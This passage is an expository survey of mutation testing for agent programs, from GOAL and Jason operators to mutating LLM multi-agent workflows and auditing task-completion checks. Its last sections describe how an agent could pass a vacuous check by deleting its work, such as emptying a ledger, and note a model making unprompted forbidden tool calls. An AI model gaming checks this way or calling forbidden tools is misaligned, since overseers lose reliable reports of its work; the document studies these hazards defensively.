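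In *Mutation Operators for the GOAL Agent Language* (2013), Savarimuthu and Winikoff proposed the first mutation operators for a language of this type. A mutation operator specifies one kind of change to a program. They derived theirs from HAZOP, a method for finding hazards in systems such as chemical plants. Engineers take each part of a design and consider what would happen if it were missing, incomplete or replaced by something else. One mutant of the block-stacking rule drops the goal instead of adopting it, and another adopts the goal of putting the table on the block.

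Savarimuthu and Winikoff examined student programs for an agent that delivers coloured blocks in a given order, to find out whether such mutations resemble real mistakes. They corrected the 36 programs that had bugs and counted how many mutations separated each one from its corrected version. Twenty-seven programs were six or fewer mutations away, including seven that were one mutation away. The mutation operators could reproduce all the bugs in only 16 programs, partly because they did not cover some features of the programming language.

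Four operators accounted for 71% of the mutations needed to match the students' bugs. They delete a rule, an action or part of a condition, or swap two neighbouring rules. Many other operators matched none of these bugs, but produced 243 of the 577 mutants when the researchers ran their tool on three example programs. A mutation score for those programs would therefore depend heavily on mistakes that the students never made.

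*Mutation Testing for Jason Agents* (Huang, Alexander and Clark, 2014) proposed 24 operators for Jason, a similar language, and presented a tool that applies 13 of them. The tool lets the tester decide what counts as killing a mutant, because comparing all of an agent's behaviour would be slow and would kill mutants over differences that don't matter. For a robot that carries garbage to an incinerator, a test killed a mutant if any garbage remained when time ran out.

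The researchers wrote ten tests that met standard criteria for exercising all of the robot's plans, but a faulty mutant still survived. The original robot stores only the last place where it found garbage, while the mutant stores every such place. If the mutant crosses an old one on its way back from the incinerator, it stops there and resumes its slow search too early. It never crossed one in the ten tests, so the researchers killed it by adding a test with one piece of garbage on the route to another.

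### Changing what the language means

Programmers also make mistakes because they misunderstand a language. In *Semantic Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang and Alexander (2015) simulate these mistakes by changing the interpreter while keeping the program's text the same. They call the result a semantic mutant. For example, the Jason interpreter chooses the first plan whose conditions hold, but a programmer might expect it to choose every such plan.

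One of their test programs controls a robot that serves its owner beer up to a limit. When they changed the interpreter to choose every applicable plan, none of their 40 tests detected the change. It affects the robot's behaviour only if the fridge runs out of beer just as the owner reaches the limit, because the plans for both situations then apply, and no test covered that case.

A surviving semantic mutant can be a good sign, because the program may work under either interpretation. Huang (2016), in *Mutation for Multi-Agent Systems*, applied 13 such changes to eight agent programs from four projects. Of the 82 mutants that could affect a program, the tests killed 22 and missed 4, and the other 56 were equivalent. One equivalent change let an agent advance all its current plans in each cycle instead of only one. It reduced the average running time of six of the eight programs by 5% to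 36%.

### An airline workflow and its 35 mutants

Agents built on language models are instructed in ordinary language instead of formal rules. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines mutation operators for four parts of such an agent: its prompts, tools, model and context. A well-designed agent should behave the same after a minor rewording of its prompt, but differently if an instruction is removed.

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) mutate the links between agents that work together. They describe a workflow as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools. A permission links an agent to a tool it is meant to use, a restriction links it to a tool it must not call, and a delegation links it to another agent that can take over the conversation.

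The main example is an airline customer-service workflow published by OpenAI. A triage agent receives each message and passes the customer to an FAQ agent, which can look up answers, or to a seat-booking agent, which can change seats. Both of these agents can pass the customer back. The graph has three agents, two tools, two permissions, four restrictions and four delegations. One restriction forbids the FAQ agent from changing seats.

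Each of the fourteen operators makes one change to the graph or to the contents of its nodes. The numbers in brackets show how many mutants of the airline workflow each operator produces.

| Part changed | Operators |
|---|---|
| Delegations | remove (4), redirect (4), reverse (0), add (3) |
| Tools | remove a permission (2), redirect a permission to another tool (2), make a tool fail (4), rename a tool (2) |
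| Restrictions | turn a restriction into a permission (4), turn a permission into a restriction (2), remove a restriction (4) |
| Agents | remove an agent (2), swap two agents' instructions (0), delete an agent's instructions (2) |

Reversing a delegation produces no mutants here because every delegation already has a counterpart in the other direction. Swapping the two specialists' instructions produces none because the instructions are identical.

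### Deciding when a test has killed a mutant

A language model may respond differently to the same message, so a difference between the original and a mutant may be due to chance. Kahani and Bagherzadeh run each test three times on each version. The runs of the original establish its usual behaviour, and the test kills the mutant if at least two of the mutant's three runs differ from that. They use three criteria for what counts as a difference:

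- Structure: the agents use different tools or delegations, or the record of blocked calls changes.
- Outcome: the sequence of steps changes, or the agent now fails at a task that it used to complete, or the reverse.
- Safety: an agent succeeds in making a call that the original workflow forbids.

Suppose the FAQ agent's lookup tool starts returning errors. The agent may still call the tool, so the structure stays the same, but the agent now tells the customer that it can't answer. The outcome criterion detects this change.

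Voting reduces the number of accidental kills but does not eliminate them. Suppose an unchanged workflow departs from its usual behaviour in one run out of ten, independently each time. The chance that at least two of three runs do so is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

A harmless mutant would therefore survive a single test about 97% of the time. But a mutant counts as killed if it fails even one test, so a set of ten tests would kill a harmless mutant about 25% of the time. Kahani and Bagherzadeh limit this risk by running each mutant only on tests that concern the changed part. They don't report a rate of accidental kills, but could estimate it by running unchanged copies of each workflow as if they were mutants.

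*Bounded Loops* recommends giving each mutant a deadline and counting a missed deadline as a kill. It describes a case where undoing a repair made the program run forever, so the test never failed.

### What the smaller test suites missed

Each test comes from one part of the graph. For the airline there are 13: three that try to reach an agent, two that use a permitted tool, four that follow a delegation and four that attempt a forbidden call. A language model turns each one into a customer's message. The reference suite contains all the tests for a workflow, while three smaller suites imitate common practice:

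- The developer suite covers the parts of the workflow near the agent that receives the first message.
- The task-success suite tries to reach each agent and to use one of its tools.
- The random suite contains a tenth of the tests.

The experiment covered ten workflows, 1,084 mutants and 29,601 runs, all with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. The table gives the share of killable mutants that each suite killed.

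| Suite | Structure (983 mutants) | Outcome (1,010 mutants) | Safety (177 mutants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task-success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Reference | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The structure and outcome scores are similar largely because the criteria overlap. If an agent uses a different tool, its sequence of steps changes as well, so the outcome criterion registers nearly everything that the structure criterion does. The similarity therefore doesn't show that customers would notice structural faults.

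Tests of task success often miss a lost prohibition because they cover permitted actions. If a customer asks how many bags they may bring, the FAQ agent looks up the answer whether or not it is allowed to change seats. Unless the agent tries to change a seat, removing the restriction has no effect, and the rule "the FAQ agent never changes a seat" passes vacuously, as the shutdown formula did when nobody pressed the button.

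The smaller suites still caught about half of the safety mutants, because GPT-4.1 mini sometimes made a forbidden call that the test had not prompted. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that these suites would score zero on safety with an idealised model that never made such calls.

The task-success suite is also stricter than the real suites it represents. Its tasks are similar, but the researchers check tools and delegations as well as task completion. A suite that checked only task completion could not catch more mutants under the outcome criterion, and would probably catch fewer.

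### Why the reference suite scores 1.000

Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a mutant as killable only if at least one test for the changed part kills it. The reference suite contains all those tests, so it kills every killable mutant by definition. They acknowledge this and use the suite only as an upper bound.

The definition excludes 101 of the 1,084 mutants from the structure score. Some of these are presumably equivalent, but others may be faults that no test revealed. For example, 18 of the 80 mutants with a failing tool had no detectable effect under the outcome criterion. If all 1,084 mutants counted, the reference suite would score about 0.91 on structure and the developer suite about 0.65.

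*Bounded Loops* proves more generally that if researchers discard every mutant that the check being tested fails to detect, the check appears to make no errors, however bad it is.

The gap between the suites is also partly due to their different sizes. The reference suite has 13 tests for the airline, while the task-success suite has five. Across the ten workflows, 248 of the 403 possible tests attempt a forbidden call, and the task-success suite leaves out tests of this kind.

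### A removed restriction that leaves the tool uncallable

The smaller suites did worst on mutants that remove a restriction, catching 19% to 28% of them under the outcome criterion. Kahani and Bagherzadeh say this is because an agent seldom does what the restriction had prohibited. But elsewhere they state that removing a restriction does not grant a permission, so the agent still cannot call the tool.

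Their results support the second statement. Turning a restriction into a permission led to a forbidden call in 116 of 126 mutants, whereas removing the restriction did so in none of 126.

Even so, 100 of the mutants with a removed restriction counted as killable under the outcome criterion. The tests probably detected a change in how the call failed. With the restriction in place, the system intercepts the call and records it as blocked. Without the restriction, the call may fail in another way, and the agent may respond differently. A test can detect these changes only if it causes the agent to attempt the call.

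A test therefore kills one of these mutants by detecting a missing safeguard, not a forbidden act by an agent. This is still useful because a valid workflow cannot both permit and restrict the same call. The restriction would conflict with a later edit that permitted the call, and deleting it removes that conflict. However, the low scores are weak evidence of how often tests miss an agent that has gained access to a forbidden tool. The scores for mutants that turn a restriction into a permission are more relevant, and they ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 for the smaller suites.

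### Completion checks that accept missing work

Many agent systems use a program to check whether an agent has finished its task. *Bounded Loops* calls such a check vacuous if it passes when the work it should examine is absent or empty. An agent can pass a vacuous check by deleting its work.

One check in the authors' own software required a ledger's debits to equal its credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions, so an agent could pass the check by deleting every row. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the check did not enforce this.

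Another check looked for invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, so it missed any citation to a report not on the list. It passed an invented case cited to one of those reports because the search found no citations to verify.

The authors tested the checks in a catalogue of 69 tasks by damaging finished work and seeing whether the checks noticed. They report 47 vacuous checks in code that had already passed review and shipped. Their breakdown supports a smaller number:

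| Defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted bad work | 20 |
| Still accepted bad work after a partial repair | 14 |
| Rejected good work | 2 |
| Reported bad work as a failure of the check itself | 11 |

Only the 34 cases in the first two rows involve accepting bad work. A separate scan of the system's own 2,811 test functions found 14 that were vacuous. One was meant to check that no tool accepts a file path, but it passed even when there were no tools.

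After the repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. The researchers recognised that this showed only that their original mutations could no longer expose faults in the checks. They froze the checks and tried new mutations that kept the form of the work but removed its content. The checks accepted 14 of these 60 mutants, or 23.3%. One was a data-processing agreement with clause headings but no text under them. The researchers had already repaired the same fault in a check for another type of document.

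The checks accepted 21 of the original 67 mutants, but the researchers excluded seven of these after deciding that the checks had been right to accept them. For instance, an empty test obeys a rule against fixed pauses in tests.

The checks accepted 23.3% of the emptied-out work, which doesn't mean that 23.3% of the checks are vacuous. The same team chose the tasks and wrote the checks and mutations, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

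The remedy is to require first that the work exists. The ledger check now looks for the identifiers of the original transactions, so it also catches an agent that deletes only some of them. However, a check that requires too much content will reject legitimate work. Wrongful rejections were therefore measured too, and the later experiment found none among 35 harmless changes.

Requiring that something exist does not help if the thing being checked supplies the answer. One rule required every passing verdict to include a reason, but the code relied on the text object holding the reason to report whether it was empty, and a specially written object could report this falsely. The mutations in *Bounded Loops* could not produce this fault, because they change an agent's work and the fault was in the code that reads the verdict. Two commercial AI agents found it, along with two similar faults,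 when asked to audit the code. Canedo's holding-pattern test had a similar weakness, because it took its expected value from the simulator it was testing.
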